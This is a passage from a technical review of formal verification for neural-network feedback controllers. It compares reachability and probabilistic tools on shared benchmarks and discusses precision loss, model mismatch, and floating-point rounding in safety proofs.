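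The table omits supermartingale certificates, which cover both unlimited time and random noise. However, Žikelić and colleagues had to train the controller along with the certificate, and their maze example has only two state variables.

Step-by-step tools handle the largest plants partly because their sets can grow until the horizon, as long as they avoid the failure set.

The tools an engineer can use often depend on the type of action. Most competition tools are for controllers that output a number, such as an acceleration, while the template method, MOSAIC and the IMDP method are for controllers that pick from a list. Bacci designed these three for different sources of uncertainty: noisy sensors, faulty actuators and random policies. Neither probabilistic method therefore covers a random policy with faulty actuators, although combining the two methods looks straightforward. For example,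 if the policy brakes with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and a brake command fails with probability 0.1, the car brakes with a probability between 0.27 and 0.45.

### Where precision is lost

A verifier may fail to prove a safe controller safe because its bounds on the network are loose, its sets have the wrong shape, or it merges states that behave differently.

Loose network bounds affect MOSAIC, the step-by-step tools that use linear relaxations, and the IMDP method, whose softmax intervals treat the logits as independent. The template method avoids this error because its MILP describes the network exactly, provided M is valid. Tian and colleagues avoided it by replacing the network with linear formulas. They could then verify a 12-variable quadrotor over up to seven times as many steps as existing tools, though the controllers were not identical. They also found that, for the same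 system, two networks that differed only in their weights could give very different verification results.

The shape used to represent sets affects precision in every method that stores them. In the 2021 cruise-control tests, verification with boxes or octagons proved no agent safe, while verification with the custom template proved 20 of 22 safe. That last count is in doubt because the published starting conditions are inconsistent.

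Merging affects both the IMDP method and the cell graphs, since each cell is a merged set of states. In the 2022 bouncing-ball test with boxes, merging raised the bound on the failure probability from 0.006 to 0.63. Octagons gave a bound of 0 for the same task. If the policy was the same, the boxes' shape caused the error of 0.006 and merging caused the rest. MOSAIC doesn't merge boxes, so it has to store far more of them.

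The template method also discards a polyhedron that lies inside an earlier one, without losing precision. It checks only whether the loop can reach failure, and any state reachable from the smaller polyhedron is also reachable from the larger one, which the verifier has kept. The IMDP method, by contrast, assigns the larger region's failure probability to the smaller one.

With a nonlinear plant, enclosing the plant's own formulas adds another error. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, the vehicle's speed multiplies the sine and cosine of its heading. Akinwande and colleagues compared enclosing each product as a whole with enclosing its factors separately and combining the results. By step 15, the separate enclosures gave a set with 3.3 times less volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. With four state variables, that volume ratio corresponds to sides only about 26% shorter.

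An engineer who gets an inconclusive result can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as by turning off merging or replacing boxes with octagons.

### Experiments on the same problems

Akinwande and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 discrete-time competition instances. The other tools were CORA, immrax, CROWN-Reach and two MILP tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the network and the plant together. CLIPPER solved ten instances, while CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved four each. The MILP tools could not accept the other eight instances, in seven cases because the controller was not a ReLU network.

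The table gives times in seconds for four instances with true specifications. A dash means that the tool reached no verdict.

| Tool | Cruise control | TORA | Unicycle | Attitude control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 79 | 3.5 |
| CORA | 60 | 2.0 | 13 | – |
| immrax | 10 | 6.1 | – | 20 |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | – | 2.4 |
| OvertPoly | 12 | 562 | 3,941 | Not supported |
| OVERTVerify | 111 | 984 | 16,348 | Not supported |

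OVERTVerify took four and a half hours on the unicycle, which CORA verified in 13 seconds. CORA produced the tightest final set on six instances, CLIPPER on two, and the two MILP tools on none, despite their extra computation.

CLIPPER's developers produced these results, adapting CROWN-Reach and immrax to discrete time for the comparison. In discrete time, CORA neither verified nor falsified the quadrotor, which it had verified at the competition.

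All six tools analyze behavior only up to a fixed time horizon. Experiments that include unbounded-time methods are much narrower. Bacci and colleagues compared the template method only with their range-analysis baseline, and Vinzent and colleagues compared predicate abstraction with the model checker nuXmv. Neither group compared the template method with a modern invariant-set check on the same controller.

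The cruise-control experiments of 2021 and 2022 used different setups, so the 2021 proofs and the 2022 bound of 0.031 over seven steps don't show which method is more precise. In 2021, the cars start 30 to 50 m apart, and the rear car is 8 m/s faster. In 2022, they start 3 to 10 m apart, and the rear car is at most 4 m/s faster. If neither car changed speed, the worst starting state would lead to a crash after 3.75 seconds in the first case and 0.75 seconds in the second. The 2021 controllers were deterministic, while the 2022 policy was random. The time limit was 300 seconds in 2021 and three hours in 2022.

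A fairer test would give the template method and MOSAIC the same deterministic controller with no actuator faults. Each part of a box would then lead to a single next box with probability 1, so every MOSAIC bound would be either 0 or 1. Researchers could compare the two methods directly over the same number of steps. None of the papers on these methods reports such a test.

### When the model differs from the plant

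A verifier can allow for modelling errors by enlarging the disturbance set C, but someone has to know how large the errors can be.

A larger invariant set can make a safety proof more robust to model error, as the lane-keeping loop shows. Suppose the vehicle's real position after each step may differ from the model's prediction by up to e metres. One step then takes the interval [−a, a] to [−(a/2 + 1 + e), a/2 + 1 + e], so the interval is invariant only if a is at least 2 + 2e. With walls at 3 m, a proof exists as long as e is less than 0.5 m. If the proof uses the original model's smallest invariant interval, [−2, 2], any error can take the vehicle outside it.

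MOSAIC and the IMDP method have no disturbance set, so a verifier would have to widen each computed region by the possible modelling error. MOSAIC also needs accurate fault probabilities. In the example of the car that needs one of two brake commands to work, raising each command's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.15 raises the crash probability from 0.01 to 0.0225. An engineer who knows only that the failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.15 could use that interval in an IMDP and report the higher crash probability.

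Reliable limits are hard to find for medical models. *Vancomycert* treats the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several. Its proof allows for differences between patients but assumes that each patient's absorption and elimination rates stay constant, even though the drug can damage the kidneys that remove it. If the absorption rate is 1 per hour, a drop in the elimination rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour raises the peak from a single dose by about 10%, so a first dose meant to peak at the safety limit would exceed it by that much.

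The paper describes adding up the concentrations from separate doses as a cautious estimate, because the body removes the drug faster when there is more of it. The model already includes this effect, since elimination is proportional to concentration. The sum therefore equals the total concentration exactly and provides no margin for errors in the model.

Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch as an open problem and ask whether a guarantee should apply to a policy, one closed loop or a set of possible environments. They also describe shielding, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. So far, researchers have tested shielding mainly on small, discrete problems. A shield that predicts the effect of an action also needs a model, so it still relies on the assumption that the model matches the real system.

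### Rounding in verifiers and controllers

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Many verifiers round their bounds outwards so that they contain the output of the ideal network with exact arithmetic, but these bounds may still miss the output of the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this can happen with interval propagation and with the linear and zonotope methods built on it. They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, and found that none was sound for every way a computer might run the network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the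 problem, because the deployed network would still round.

The researchers designed their test networks to be sensitive to rounding, and the networks classified images of handwritten digits. The results therefore don't show how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary controller.

Rounding error is most likely to change the choice of a controller that picks from a list of actions when two outputs nearly tie. In the toy cruise-control loop, the ego car drives slowly if the gap is at most 4, and the interval [3, 5] is invariant. If rounding makes the controller drive slowly at a gap of 4.0005, the next gap is 5.0005, which is outside the interval. A verifier can allow for this by considering both actions whenever their outputs differ by no more than a proven limit on the rounding error. With a limit of 0.001, the calculation finishes after two steps instead of one, and the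 gap never falls below 2.999.

MILP solvers add their own rounding problem because they accept small violations of the constraints. If a solver accepts d = 0.00001 as zero and M is 100,000, the big-M constraint y − z ≤ M·d lets a neuron's output be too high by up to 1. An engineer therefore can't make the encoding safe just by choosing a very large M. Szász and colleagues note that verifiers based on bound propagation avoid this kind of solver error.

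The problem is much easier if the computer always uses the same precision and adds numbers in the same order. Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order and rounding rules as that network. A small controller on a single processor core may keep the precision and order fixed, but graphics processors often change the order from run to run. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

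*TAO* (2025) describes other systems that make results repeatable by using special software libraries or recording rounding decisions, which slows them considerably and takes considerable engineering work. TAO itself allows small differences in results between computers and checks that a result lies within a tolerance. Some of its tolerances come from the floating-point standard and others from measurements, but only those from the standard could support a safety proof.

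*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with certifying a network as it runs in floating point. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change for a given change in input. The paper cites a MILP method for sound floating-point verification. Such methods could replace the single-step network check in a closed-loop proof, but the proof would still need to account for differences between the plant and its model.

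### The maturity of closed-loop verification

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call single-step checks the most mature class of tools for verifying reinforcement learning policies. Only three of the 17 rows in their main table cover multi-step methods. One verifies neural Lyapunov certificates, one monitors a running system with probabilistic guarantees, and one uses temporal logic on MDPs.

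The table omits the template method, MOSAIC, the IMDP method, CORA, POLAR, Verisig and the predicate-abstraction work. It also omits a 2021 method, discussed in the text, for computing the reach sets of neural feedback loops. It lists NNV as a single-step tool, although NNV verified nine closed-loop instances in the 2025 competition. Counting the table's rows therefore makes closed-loop verification look less developed than it is.

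The ARCH-COMP tools share a set of 12 benchmarks for finite horizons, so Marzari and colleagues' claim that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks is too strong there. The claim is fair for unbounded-time proofs, for which researchers still choose their own plants, controllers and time limits.

The survey's performance comparison covers only single decisions and gives no running times for closed loops. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the entire region of inputs that led to an unsafe output. PREMAP, an approximate method, found 90.8% of that region in 12.8 seconds.
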